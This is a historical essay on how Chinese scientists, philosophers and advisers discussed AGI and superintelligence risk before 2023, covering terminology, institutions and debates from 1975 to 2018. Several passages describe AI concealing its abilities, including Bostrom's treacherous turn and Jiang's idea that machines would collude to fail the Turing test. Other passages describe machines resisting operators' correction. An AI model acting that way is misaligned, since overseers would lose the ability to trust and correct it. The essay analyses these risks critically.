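# Chinese scientific attention to AGI and superintelligence risk before 2023

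## The question and the terms it needs

Chinese scientists, philosophers and official advisers wrote about the dangers of human-level and superhuman AI for years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. Their work appeared in newspapers, professional magazines, engineering journals and official codes of ethics, mostly in Chinese. It remained marginal until 2023. Discussion "really took off" that year, said Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It is still unclear how much of the earlier writing there was, how serious it was and whom it reached.

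Specialists give different dates for when Chinese scientists began paying attention to these risks. Matt Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, writes that concern surfaced among China's elite scientists "around 2020". Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, also for Carnegie, write that worries about catastrophic risk had circulated among technical experts since at least the late 2010s. In Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Karson Elmgren goes back further, to a 2015 essay by the computer scientist Huang Tiejun on machines that might surpass the human brain.

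These dates conflict less than they seem to, because the starting year depends mostly on what one counts as attention. Sheehan is looking for prominent computer scientists and policy advisers who discuss safety in public and do technical work on it, and one scientist's essay from 2015 doesn't meet that test. "At least the late 2010s" also allows for an earlier start, so the essay doesn't contradict it. The two Carnegie studies agree that the first real trace in policy came in September 2021, when a government expert committee published ethical norms that called for AI to stay under human control.

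### Strong AI, AGI and what might follow

Before 2023 most Chinese authors used the term *strong AI* (强人工智能) for AI that matches human intelligence in general, sometimes implying that it is conscious. Weak AI does one kind of task. In *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) write that one strong AI system can handle every sort of intelligent behaviour, while weak AI needs a separate system for each. They also make the much larger claim that strong AI "emphasises" consciousness and has values and a worldview.

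*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most or all intellectual tasks at human level. Authors set different thresholds, but the English term does not imply inner experience. Translations nonetheless use it interchangeably with "strong AI". The paper by Liu and colleagues has "strong AI" in its Chinese title and "artificial general intelligence" in its official English title, and its reference list translates the titles of two Chinese essays from 2018 the same way. Anyone who reads only the English can miss that a Chinese author who opposes strong AI may object to machines being conscious, not to their being very capable.

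Even the term "consciousness" needs some care. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, one of the founders of AI research in China, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Elmgren guesses in Logogram that Zhang means something like an AI having stable long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and an ability to plan. This reading is charitable and probably sensible.

*Superintelligence* (超级智能) is AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Much of the vocabulary around it comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which Liu and colleagues cite repeatedly. Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, notes that philosophers call the danger of superintelligence an "existential problem", social scientists an "ontological risk" and natural scientists a "catastrophic risk". A search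 for any one of these phrases will miss texts that use only the others.

An *intelligence explosion* is one route from AGI to superintelligence. If engineers build a system that can do their own job of designing AI, it would design a better successor, which would also be a better designer, and after a few rounds the machines would surpass human ability. The argument assumes that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. If the remaining problems get harder faster than the designer gets better, the process slows down instead of accelerating.

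*Loss of control* is a state in which people can no longer correct, limit or stop an AI system. An intelligence explosion could lead to it, but so could a system that obeys while it is weak and stops obeying once it is strong, which Bostrom called the treacherous turn. Early testing would then be much less informative. Liu and colleagues conclude that an AGI's good behaviour early in development is no sound basis for predicting how reliable it will be later.

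*Alignment* is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour fit human values and intentions. An aligned system would need less restraint, or none. This word, too, can be missing from papers that discuss the subject. Liu and colleagues never use it in their 2021 paper, but they write about the same problem in terms of selecting an AGI's motivations and loading human values into it.

### One word for safety and security

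The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". In *The State of AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI (2024) defines AI safety as protecting people against broadly harmful consequences of AI systems, such as accidents and misuse, and AI security as protecting the systems themselves from attack and compromise. A Chinese author can use *anquan* for either subject without specifying which one is meant.

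The *AI Security White Paper*, which English readers know from DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry. The white paper mentions Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics and the 2017 Asilomar Principles, a set of 23 principles for AI that it links to Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. It calls for "effective control" over AI's risks, "secure and controllable" development, and AI more consistent with human values. If a reader saw only those phrases, and "security" in the title were changed to "safety", a state think tank would appear to be worried about runaway machines.

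CAICT was mostly not writing about AGI or superintelligence risk. It lists holes in network infrastructure, biased or tampered training data, leaks of private data, opaque algorithms and harmful online content, followed by unemployment and threats to the military and the political system. It uses "secure and controllable" to describe sensors, chips and basic algorithms that China should be able to develop without depending on foreign suppliers. One line in its long set of recommendations mentions human values, but CAICT doesn't develop the point.

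The 2021 paper can be misread in the opposite way, because "security risks" in its English title suggests hacking. Its main concern is an AI that improves itself beyond human understanding and stops taking orders. It also discusses hackers a few paragraphs earlier, and it uses *anquan* for both kinds of risk.

Professional translators face the same problem. The national committee for information security standards, known as TC260, used the word "security" in the English title of its 2023 draft standard for generative AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology published it in English as TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023), because its translators judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and much less with sabotage. That choice is defensible, but an English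 reader may expect a "safety" standard to cover loss of control, and this draft does not. Its requirements concern such things as screening training data, and one of them bars any source in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information".

"Controllable" causes similar confusion. Party leaders have long wanted AI that is "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and Sheehan reads the phrase, in context, as a demand for national security and sovereign control over the technology. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), Alex Colville warns Western researchers more generally against treating Chinese statements on AI safety as evidence of a shared fear of rogue AI, since the Chinese standards that define the term in practice put political security first. His evidence comes from 2025 and concerns regulators and companies, so it isn't a reason to discount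 a scientist who explains how a machine might escape control. But the word *anquan* in an official text doesn't by itself show concern about that risk.

### Who was speaking, and to whom

Five institutions come up repeatedly in the record:

- The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) is a non-profit research body, founded in 2018 with state backing, which Huang Tiejun later led.
- The Chinese Academy of Sciences is the national academy for the natural sciences, and it also runs research institutes, among them the Institute of Automation in Beijing.
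- The Chinese Academy of Engineering is the equivalent body for engineers; it advises the government, and one of its consultancy projects paid for the 2021 paper.
- The China Computer Federation is the professional association of Chinese computer scientists, with a members' magazine that carried an exchange on strong AI in 2018.
- The Ministry of Science and Technology is the government department for research policy, and in 2019 it set up the expert committee that wrote the 2021 norms.

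The list leaves out company heads because they play a smaller part in the AI policy debate in China than in the United States, where technology executives often dominate it. Sheehan writes that Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate, while academics sit on the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them as policy takes shape. Singer and colleagues describe academics as main channels for policy ideas and note that some advise senior Party leaders. Gao Wen of Peking University, who co-wrote the 2021 paper, was the only scientist who had led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, when Sheehan wrote in 2024.

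So a few papers by professors with access to government could matter more in China than their number suggests. Access does not guarantee influence, though, and Sheehan says it was unclear at first whether Gao's concerns had entered government deliberations at all. Close ties to the government also constrain research. University presidents are generally Party officials, as Singer and colleagues note, and research priorities tend to align with national ones.

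Much of the record exists only in Chinese, and some of it is no longer online. Its authors also faced political limits on what they could say, although according to Logogram they had considerable leeway where the leadership had not yet settled on a view.

### Four kinds of evidence

Chinese documents that discussed AGI risk before 2023 vary so much in weight that one reader could cite a long list of them to show that China took the risk seriously, while another could dismiss nearly all of them. It helps to distinguish passing mentions, developed arguments, technical research and binding rules.

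A passing mention, such as CAICT's reference to Hawking and Musk, shows little more than that the author had heard of the problem. Talks are harder to classify. According to Sheehan, Andrew Yao, a Tsinghua computer scientist and Turing Award winner, referred to safety issues in public from around 2020, but those references could have been anything from a sentence to half a lecture.

In a worked argument, the author explains how the harm would come about in enough detail that a reader can reject a particular step, though the argument may still be poor. Huang's 2015 essay qualifies, even though he was hopeful about the outcome. The 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues also qualifies, despite the word "technical" in its title, because they survey dangers and propose lines of research but report no experiment.

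Technical research means a method, an experiment or a test that other people can repeat. Later statistics on such research are a bad guide to the years before 2023. Concordia AI counted an average of six Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, over seven months of 2023, and nearly fifteen a month over the following half-year. But its data begin in April 2023, and it leaves out work on smaller models, which it acknowledges excludes many safety-relevant papers. It places even GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, below the frontier. Almost no work from before ChatGPT would meet that standard, whatever Chinese laboratories had been doing. A looser standard would include too much, because plenty of work on making neural networks robust or explainable had nothing to do with AGI. The best contemporary testimony is probably from Liu and colleagues,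 who complained in 2021 that Chinese academia and industry concentrated on developing AI and rarely paid attention to AGI safety. They had some interest in saying so because they were proposing a research agenda, but they also knew the field from inside.

A rule has force if an authority can enforce it. Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*, describes Chinese AI policy as a set of layers running from binding regulation to softer, voluntary measures. The 2021 norms, the official text that called for human control over AI, sit near the soft end. They are soft law, meaning published principles with no penalty for breach, and they came from a single ministry's committee. In 2021 and 2022 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued binding regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes that required companies to carry out *anquan* evaluations. According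 to Sheehan, these evaluations were meant to prevent politically sensitive content and infringements of citizens' economic and social rights. Concordia AI noted in *New report on the state of AI safety in China* (2023) that the government could adapt such tools to the risks of advanced AI but was not then doing so.

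## First Chinese arguments about superintelligence, up to 2016

In 1975 the journal of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou published Xiong (1975), *围绕“机器能否思维”的思想斗争* ("The Ideological Struggle over 'Whether Machines Can Think'"), which describes a robot uprising in order to dismiss the idea. It retells a Western book in which robots take over one kind of work after another, learn from experience, realise that they are independent, seize the energy supply and enslave or destroy people. Xiong Maosheng of the university's philosophy department had led the writing, which ended in November 1963, and the journal printed the text after his death. He argues that a computer extends the brain as a telescope extends the eye, and can no more think by itself than a telescope can see. Much of the rest concerns the motives of people who disagree. Xiong says that capitalists like the idea of thinking machines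 because machines don't strike, and that Western intellectuals such as Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, mistake the coming end of capitalism for the end of humanity. The editors added that the text would help readers attack the theory of the "devaluation of the human brain", whose chief promoters now included Soviet "revisionists", so a Chinese scholar who took the danger seriously in 1975 would have been on the wrong side of a political struggle.

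### Foreign visitors, books and warnings

When Chinese authors returned to the scenario in earnest, much of their material came from abroad. One foreign forecaster, Hugo de Garis, worked in China. He was an Australian who tried to evolve neural networks directly in computer chips, and he taught at Wuhan University and then at Xiamen University. Danaylov (2012), in *Hugo de Garis on AI*, introduces him as the past director of Xiamen's Artificial Brain Lab and the author of a "doomsday book", *The Artilect War*. According to Wikipedia's *ヒューゴ・デ・ガリス* (2022), he retired from Xiamen in 2010. According to the fan-written Fandom entry *Hugo de Garis*, he believes that supporters and opponents of intelligent machines will almost inevitably fight a war before 2100, with billions of deaths, and that AIs may eliminate the human race.

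A Chinese university put someone who predicted a machine takeover in charge of a laboratory. The appointment shows tolerance, or perhaps indifference, more than influence. The Chinese authors who argued about superintelligence in 2015 responded mainly to other foreigners. The international conference on artificial general intelligence, a small annual meeting of researchers who openly aimed at human-level AI, was also held in Beijing in 2013, as AGI-13. A translated book could reach far more people than this specialist event.

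The two books that mattered most were *The Singularity Is Near*, by the American inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which came out in Chinese in October 2011, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which followed in 2015. Zhai and Peng (2016) give both dates in the notes to *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* ("How Will 'Strong Artificial Intelligence' Change the World?"). Kurzweil forecasts that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence by 2045 and that people will merge with the machines, and he welcomes this. Bostrom asks how people could keep control of a machine more intelligent than they are.

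The Chinese arguments of 2015 were mostly about Kurzweil and his predicted date for the singularity. Bostrom soon drew similar attention. Six of the 23 notes in Zhai and Peng cite his book, and the 2021 paper by Liu and colleagues borrowed his idea of "motivation selection".

Warnings from famous scientists reached China faster than books did. In June 2014 Stephen Hawking said on American television that AI might become a real danger in the not too distant future. Eight days later two Chinese roboticists responded in the Science and Technology Daily article *机器人“进化”卡在哪？* (2014) ("Where Is Robot 'Evolution' Stuck?"). Wu Xinyu, of the Shenzhen Institutes of Advanced Technology, disagreed with Hawking, at least about the short term. He said brain scientists couldn't explain human creativity and imagination, and asked how engineers could then make a robot think like a person.

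Zhao Shuying, who ran the institute for AI and robotics at Northeastern University in China, largely agreed with Hawking. When the television host asked him why people shouldn't be excited about fighting robots, Hawking had answered that people would lose, and Zhao said she would give the same answer. Robots already worked in the deep sea and in outer space, where people could not go, and could build more robots on a production line. She admired the technology and did not sound frightened, and said she dared to say what it could do but not what it couldn't. Both scientists were reacting to Hawking's remarks and did not yet offer arguments about how the danger would arise or what anyone should do about it.

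### Huang Tiejun's super brain

Huang Tiejun made an argument about superintelligence in his January 2015 essay "Can Humans Build a Super Brain?", published in *China Reading Weekly*, a newspaper about books.

His argument started from the premise that the brain is a physical object. According to Logogram, he saw no fundamental barrier to approximating it, either in a physical device or in a simulation. He reasoned that a good enough approximation would have the brain's abilities. Because technology was improving exponentially, he thought people would know by 2025 whether machines could surpass them. He seems to have expected AGI, running on analogue hardware, around 2045.

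Copying partly answers Wu's objection. Wu assumed that engineers must understand creativity before they can build it, but an accurate enough copy of a mechanism behaves like the original even if nobody has a theory of why it works. Liu Liyuan (2015), in *智能机器人会超越人类吗* ("Will Intelligent Robots Surpass Humans?"), an article for the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao, describes how hard an accurate copy of the brain would be to make. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons joined by 100 trillion connections, and their states change 10 to 100 times a second. Scientists did not understand how even the nematode worm's 302 neurons worked together. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain project to simulate a brain on a supercomputer, had claimed in 2009 that he would have a full picture of human consciousness within ten years. By 2015 his laboratory had simulated a single unit of a mouse's cortex.

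Huang's claim that copying is possible in principle survives this, but his dates are harder to defend. If nobody knows how far away a target is, a technology can improve exponentially for decades and still be far from it.

The next step was from a machine that equals the brain to one that surpasses it. As Logogram reports them, Huang's reasons were the following:

- Engineers would reproduce the function of the brain.
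- Machines would have ever more data to learn from.
- Electronic devices outperform biological tissue.
- Machines could run continuously and indefinitely, cooperate in any number and repeatedly improve themselves.

This is the stronger half of the argument. A machine that matched a human brain but ran on faster parts would be ahead of people even before it improved itself. It would not need sleep, and it would not die and leave a successor to start again from infancy. An intelligence explosion would widen the gap, but the argument works without one. The reasons also don't all depend on copying a brain. The most capable AI systems since then have instead learned from data, the second item on the list.

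Huang thought a super brain might be less "psychologically narrow-minded" than humanity, and that people could use it to overcome their physical limits and join a grander course of evolution. He acknowledged that he might be too optimistic, writing that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". He ended with a Classical Chinese translation of Alan Turing's remark that we can see only a short distance ahead, but can see plenty there that needs to be done.

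The hope doesn't follow from Huang's four reasons, which explain why such machines would be powerful but not whether they would be kind. His argument also gives some reason to doubt it, because a faithful copy of a human brain should inherit human rivalry and vanity along with human intelligence. If the machine isn't a faithful copy, we can't infer its goals from how brains work. Huang returned to strong AI in 2018, in a reply to the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua.

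### William Yang Wang and "junk science"

Far more people probably encountered the idea of superintelligence through a translated blog post. In January 2015 the American blogger Tim Urban published a long essay on the road to superintelligence. A Chinese translation appeared in February and spread widely on the messaging app WeChat, under a title that advertised it as the strongest argument on the subject. Urban ends by comparing a superintelligence's arrival on Earth to that of an all-powerful god, and asking whether the god will be kind.

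Wang (2015) published *奇点理论* ("Singularity Theory") in the magazine of the China Computer Federation in June 2015. William Yang Wang was then a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon University in the United States, working on machine learning and language. He wrote that many readers were now asking whether AI had advanced so far that humanity could only wait to die. His subtitle asks whether the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence overtakes ours, is a scientific theory or junk science, and he firmly concludes that it is junk science.

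Wang begins with the US National Academy of Sciences' definition of a theory as a well-founded explanation of some part of nature that brings together facts, laws, inferences and tested hypotheses. Kurzweil has no mathematical statement of his theory, no proof, no measure anyone could check and no repeatable experiment. In the ten years since Kurzweil's book, Wang writes, the theory had produced no useful technology, and mainstream AI researchers had never accepted it.

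This is a fair judgement on Kurzweil. According to his "law of accelerating returns", a more developed society also develops faster. In Liu Liyuan's account of it, the pace in 2000 was five times the twentieth-century average, and humanity will make a thousand times as much progress in the twenty-first century as in the twentieth. The thousandfold figure has no unit of progress, so no observation could show it to be wrong.

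But a warning doesn't have to be a scientific theory. Huang's argument is a series of conditional steps, and a critic can dispute any of them without waiting for an experiment. The Academy's standard would also rule out Wang's own conclusion that there is "completely no need to worry", because no tested theory supports that either.

Wang spends even more space on Kurzweil himself. A search of the paper archive of AAAI, the main international AI association, turned up nothing by Kurzweil or about his theory. Kurzweil claims to have invented speech recognition and speech synthesis, but Wang traces both to other people, from Bell Laboratories in the 1930s to IBM and Carnegie Mellon. He points out that Kurzweil sells expensive longevity supplements to people who hope to live until the singularity. For lack of space, he leaves readers to look into the inventions Kurzweil is best known for: the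 scanner, the text-recognition software and the reading machine for the blind.

Even a complete refutation of Kurzweil would leave the question open. A forecaster's sales interests are a good reason to check his claims, but they don't show whether the claims are true. Wang's twelve references include Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, the novelist who wrote in 1993 that the means to create superhuman AI would exist within thirty years. They don't include Bostrom, whose argument doesn't need Kurzweil's curves or the year 2045. Wang chose the easier opponent, though in fairness Kurzweil was also the one presented in the WeChat essay.

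His best evidence is the state of the technology, which he knew at first hand. Speech recognisers often failed with children, old people and strong regional accents. Translation between Spanish and English had made some progress, but translation from Chinese or Arabic into English was still poor. Deep learning had improved performance on old tasks such as sorting images and text, but had brought no breakthrough in reasoning, logic, planning or robotics. One of his pictures shows some text translated as "translation server error". He expected more scenes like that one when he considered whether robots might outthink or exterminate people within ten years. He ends with a remark by Justine Cassell, a researcher on conversational agents, that people should not be afraid because the robots' batteries will be dead in twenty minutes.

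Wang was right about the systems of 2015, and readers who had panicked on WeChat needed to hear it. But his list was a poor guide to the following ten years. In July 2017 Wei Hui, a computer scientist at Fudan University in Shanghai, said in Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017) that several Chinese companies were world-class at translating between Chinese and English. By then a program had also beaten a champion at Go, a game that takes a great deal of planning. Wang's reasoning had a weakness from the start, because he described present machines while Urban's readers were worried about future ones.

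### Jiang Xiaoyuan's warning

The bluntest Chinese warning of 2015 came from Jiang Xiaoyuan, a historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. An article by Liu Liyuan, published in Wenhui Bao in April, mainly presented his views. A science journal reprinted it later that year in a special issue for the World Robot Conference, which gave engineers a chance to read it too.

Jiang's main point is about timing. He says getting from weak AI to strong AI may take decades, but forecasts for the step from strong AI to superintelligence range from two years to thirty at most. He concludes that if people lose control, this will happen at the strong AI stage, and the loss will be complete by the time superintelligence arrives. He therefore argues that they must solve the control problem before strong AI exists, or very soon after at the latest.

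Jiang's argument is worked out but fragile. He claims that everyone agrees the second step will be very fast, but Wang plainly did not agree two months later. Jiang's range of two to thirty years also weakens the argument, because thirty years is about as long as the "decades" he allows for reaching strong AI, and it leaves a lot of time to make corrections. His warning is strong only if the step takes close to two years, and he gives no reason to expect that.

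Jiang is more convincing when he attacks the opposing view, held by some scholars, that an imitation can never surpass what it imitates. He replies that no theorem proves this and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He grants that machines in 2015 were still far behind people, but argues that breakthroughs can't be predicted and the next one might come soon. He calls AI and bioengineering the two most dangerous things humanity is doing.

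Jiang's example was a chess program on his own computer that kept learning from experts' games on the internet, until he won fewer than one game in five against it. He then found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases, and his winning rate rose to 70%. The programmers could fix this by adding a rule to learn from any opponent who keeps beating the program. Jiang thought it would be frightening if the program could write such a rule for itself, but admitted that there was no evidence of this.

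The other guests in the article by Liu Liyuan were not persuaded. Li Jie, who directed a centre for intelligent maintenance at the University of Cincinnati, said that software can't think, that a person always writes it, and that an AI learns only inside its program. Jiang's chess program is a partial answer to this, since it played moves that no programmer had put in. Li also doubted that a machine could have inspiration, or outdo the combined wisdom of a society even if it beat each member individually.

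Chen Zifu, a doctoral student in the history of science who had trained in computing, thought that AI would reach a high level of knowledge within about thirty years but would lack feeling and will. He also worried that nobody could control which values a machine would form from human knowledge, which contains many conflicting ones. This remark, made in passing, is close to what people now call alignment and is perhaps the most far-sighted in the article.

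Jiang said that people might not notice when AI crossed the line, and that by the time the signs were clear it could be too late. He argued that rebellious machines would surely agree among themselves to fail the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation, so as not to alarm anyone. Bostrom's treacherous turn involves the same kind of concealment. The test can't distinguish a machine that is hiding its ability from one that has none. An investigator would have to examine something else, such as the machine's internal workings, but Jiang did not discuss this. He drew mostly on films and science fiction, including stories from the journal *Nature* that he had just helped to translate.

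He did notice a point that Cassell's joke about batteries leaves out: a single body limits how much computing power a robot can hold, but connecting to the internet removes that limit. Once online, it could direct thousands of other machines, or order parts and have them assembled, without needing a body.

### AlphaGo, Zhai Zhenming and Peng Xiaoyun

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol by four games to one at Go. Unlike Jiang's chess program, it did not depend entirely on human games, because it had learned partly by playing against itself. But its engineers had designed that method of learning, so it did not pass Jiang's test of whether a machine writes its own rules.

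The match did more to draw public attention to AI than to change the arguments about it. Zhai and Peng begin their abstract by saying that AI has become a heated topic again after years of silence, and that people are worried because machines seem to have acquired the human ability to learn. A year later AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie three games to none, and Yu Hai, a sociologist at Fudan, told Wenhui Bao that many people had begun to worry about human dignity. Wei Hui thought that AlphaGo had great commercial value but not much scientific value, and said that Chinese companies had grasped its importance only after it succeeded, when they rushed to set up AI departments.

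Zhai Zhenming, a professor of philosophy at Sun Yat-sen University, where Xiong had taught, and Peng Xiaoyun, a doctoral student there, wrote to reassure people who were worried. Their conclusion is similar to Xiong's telescope analogy, but they argue for it differently. AlphaGo adjusts itself and builds on its experience, but they count this as learning only in a metaphorical sense. In their view, it lacks *intentionality*, the property of thoughts being about something, and *qualia*, the felt quality of experience. They argue that a weak AI might well pass the Turing test without having either.

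The two philosophers believe that no machine built on classical physics can have a mind in this sense, and that an explanation of consciousness will probably have to come from quantum mechanics. In their view, until then every machine, including AlphaGo, is a tool that beats people at some things, and losing control of one would be the same kind of event as losing control of an aeroplane, a high-speed train, a dam or a nuclear plant.

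They still fear that a few people will use AI to damage the freedom and dignity of everyone else by ever more convenient and hidden means. They propose developing AI in the open, so that those with power and capital can't monopolise it, and involving philosophers, artists and social scientists early. They mention a proposal by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to turn human values into code that machines can follow, and treat it as one more instance of familiar problems in the ethics of technology.

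The argument fails because a machine can be dangerous without having a mind. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without having any feelings about Go. A machine that chose actions in the world as well as AlphaGo chose moves could work against its operators without any inner experience, provided that its goal differed from theirs and their interference made the goal harder to reach. Bostrom's case depends on a machine's goals and abilities and doesn't require consciousness. A failing dam can flood a valley, but it doesn't try to stop engineers from repairing it. An AI that tried to stop its operators from correcting it would be out of control in a new sense, and the claims about qualia don't rule that out.

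The appeal to quantum mechanics, a minority position among people who study the mind, doesn't help the argument much. Even if consciousness needs quantum effects, it follows at most that classical machines have no experiences. How capable they can become is a separate question. Zhai and Peng say that without a breakthrough in explaining the mind, it makes no sense to ask whether AI is catching up with human intelligence. But for safety purposes, one can drop the word "intelligence" and ask what the machine can do.

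Zhai and Peng think quite differently about strong AI, which they define as conscious. In their view, such a being would no longer be a tool or even a machine, and it would deserve the same rights, moral status and dignity as a person. They call the fear that it could destroy humanity a private sentiment passed off as a value judgement. They argue that people who create new conscious beings without designing their individual characters have in effect had children by a new method, and that when those children take over, humanity has evolved. Even if the new beings rebelled and conquered humans, Zhai and Peng say, this would be like earlier conquests of one people by another and not the end of humanity.

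Huang had also welcomed a successor, but he allowed that it might be evil. Zhai and Peng give that possibility very little weight. Earlier conquests included massacre and enslavement, and the thought that new people were replacing old ones would not have comforted the victims. The comparison with children also works only if the new beings are conscious. On their own principles, Zhai and Peng should be most troubled by an unconscious machine powerful enough to displace people, because nobody would be left to have experiences. They don't consider this case because they have already decided that unconscious machines are only tools.

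### Raising a tiger: the 2017 debate

In July 2017, Jiang put his case to working scientists before an audience of more than 300 at a public forum that Wenhui Bao organised in Shanghai. He faced Wei Hui and Lin Longnian, a brain scientist at East China Normal University, and Yu Hai chaired. Jiang now argued that mass unemployment was a second route to disaster. AI experts said that new technology always creates new jobs, but they also said that AI could take over more than 90% of jobs, and Jiang asked whether that 90% included the new ones. He expected unemployment on that scale to make society irreversibly unstable and AI eventually to destroy humanity, but he did not explain how one would lead to the other.

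Lin disputed only the certainty of that ending. He saw a 50% chance that humans would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out humans. Jiang, who held that people should stop some technologies at the source, asked why anyone should then build the machines at all. Lin answered that American and British scientists would continue regardless, and that if China stopped, it would be weak and open to attack, as it had been a century before.

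Jiang conceded that if China didn't develop AI, others would. He recalled that Albert Einstein had urged the United States to build the atomic bomb for fear of a German one, and late in life had called for a ban on nuclear weapons. In a new book Jiang had sorted science and technology into four types, and he placed AI in the type that is controversial but that China, for now, has to pursue. He said that if China developed military AI, it should do so in the same spirit as it had built its own nuclear weapons and satellite. Given his concession, AI could be stopped at the source only if every country stopped at once, and nobody at the forum suggested how to achieve that.

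Jiang made more progress by questioning Wei about his work. Wei had described a self-driving car that checks the state of each traffic light online, because cameras confuse the lights with other red and green objects. Anyone who hacked the website could cause a crash. Wei said designers would try this approach anyway because nobody had tried it before. Jiang compared this to people who raise a tiger and tell themselves that it is still small and won't eat anyone for a long time. He asked whether it would make more sense to think about the danger before deciding whether to keep a tiger. Wei replied that while the risk is still small or controllable, researchers think more about whether something is challenging and can be done.

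Wei did accept one limit. Citing the laws on cloning, he said AI research might have to brake when it began to simulate human consciousness. According to the next day's report in Wenhui Bao (2017), Yu Hai relied on the same boundary. An engineer had asked him about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's recent claim in Beijing that inorganic beings would replace organic ones. Yu answered that this made no sense unless the inorganic beings were conscious, and he trusted future humans not to let their own creation destroy them. As with Zhai and Peng, the boundary would not protect against a machine that was dangerous but not conscious. It was not secure either. Lin told the forum that conscious robots would be a very important direction for brain-inspired AI, and that every country was sure to invest heavily in them.

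## Should strong AI be built? The debate of 2017 to 2021

At the Shanghai forum, Jiang Xiaoyuan had asked why anyone should build machines that might wipe people out. Six months later, in January 2018, the computer scientist Zhou Zhihua argued in the magazine of the China Computer Federation that nobody should build strong AI. Huang Tiejun replied in the next issue. The two essays take up only four pages, but they are probably the clearest case before 2023 of Chinese computer scientists arguing over whether strong AI ought to exist. Many of the scientists whom Chinese journalists quoted in 2017 thought strong AI was too remote to worry about, so they did not address that question.

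### Two poles of opinion

Zhu Yehua sorted the views of prominent people into two camps in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* ("Will AI Threaten Humanity? Two Poles of Opinion"), a one-page article in the journal Science and Technology Review in July 2017. Zhu put Stephen Hawking in one camp with Elon Musk, who had just told a meeting of American governors that AI was the greatest threat facing civilisation. The other camp consisted of Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua, Wang Feiyue and Yi Jianqiang of the Institute of Automation, and the engineer John Cioffi, who told a Chinese internet conference that nobody needed to worry yet about a singularity.

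Deng's reason was that progress had been narrow. Deep neural networks had advanced very quickly at perception since 2012, but each advance applied to only one field or use, and he thought strong AI was still a long way off. He said AlphaGo's victory was no evidence that machines were overtaking human wisdom, because it had drawn on data from tens of millions of games. Wang Feiyue called AI a new kind of tool. He said workers had changed roles instead of losing their jobs, since people still had to monitor the machines and guide the process.

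Neither Deng's point about timing nor Wang's about employment addresses what people should do if strong AI did arrive. The alarmed camp, as Zhu Yehua presents it, hardly raises that question either. The article quotes Hawking only on unemployment, which he expected to spread from factory workers to the middle class. A New York Times column by Kai-Fu Lee, who ran the investment firm Sinovation Ventures, prompted the article. Lee feared instead that AI would unbalance the world economy and shift global power.

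The article presents Musk and Hawking as worried about AI but no Chinese scientist or scholar, although Jiang was making his case in Shanghai the same month. A reader could easily have concluded that foreigners worried about AI and that Chinese experts knew the worry was unfounded.

Hawking's own position was less one-sided. In a video talk to a Beijing technology conference in April 2017, he said powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that nobody yet knew which. The science blog zhishifenzi printed the text of the talk. Hawking also answered eight questions from Chinese scientists, investors and internet users.

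### Zhu Songchun's crow

In late 2017, Zhu Songchun, who ran a computer vision laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, wrote a very long survey of AI in Chinese for students, reporters and curious outsiders. In it, he complained that a physicist who had studied black holes in the 1970s, and had never done any research on AI, was repeatedly brought out to predict the end of humanity. Zhu did not name the physicist, but the description fits Stephen Hawking.

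Zhu had also heard two radio hosts tell a story about Facebook in which two computers invented their own language, a superintelligence upgraded itself within seconds, and a terrified programmer saved humanity by pulling the plug. He compared such stories to a game of telephone, with each person exaggerating a little until people frighten themselves.

Hawking was not an AI researcher, which is a reason to check his claims with someone who is, and Zhu offered technical grounds of his own. In 2015 he had watched a contest near Los Angeles, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, in which robots drove a car, opened doors, closed valves and climbed stairs. He was impressed until he learned that students were steering almost every movement from behind the scenes and that the robots had practically no perception or planning of their own.

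Zhu explained what was missing by comparing two birds. A parrot repeats phrases without connecting them to anything in the world, and he thought the chatbots of 2017 did the same. A wild crow filmed in Japan had learned to crack nuts by dropping them in front of cars, then moved to a pedestrian crossing, where it could collect the food safely once the traffic stopped. Nobody had trained it on millions of labelled examples, and by Zhu's estimate its brain ran on 0.1 to 0.2 watts. He wanted researchers to stop using big data for small tasks and to look for systems that learn many tasks from little data.

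The crow is a good argument that the machines of 2017 were not close to human understanding, but it gives little reason not to worry about later ones. Zhu himself found it encouraging because he thought it proved that a solution exists, so real AI need not be far away if researchers choose the right direction. He was aiming at machines that perceive, reason, learn and act entirely on their own, and anyone who hopes to build them has more reason than most to ask how people would control them.

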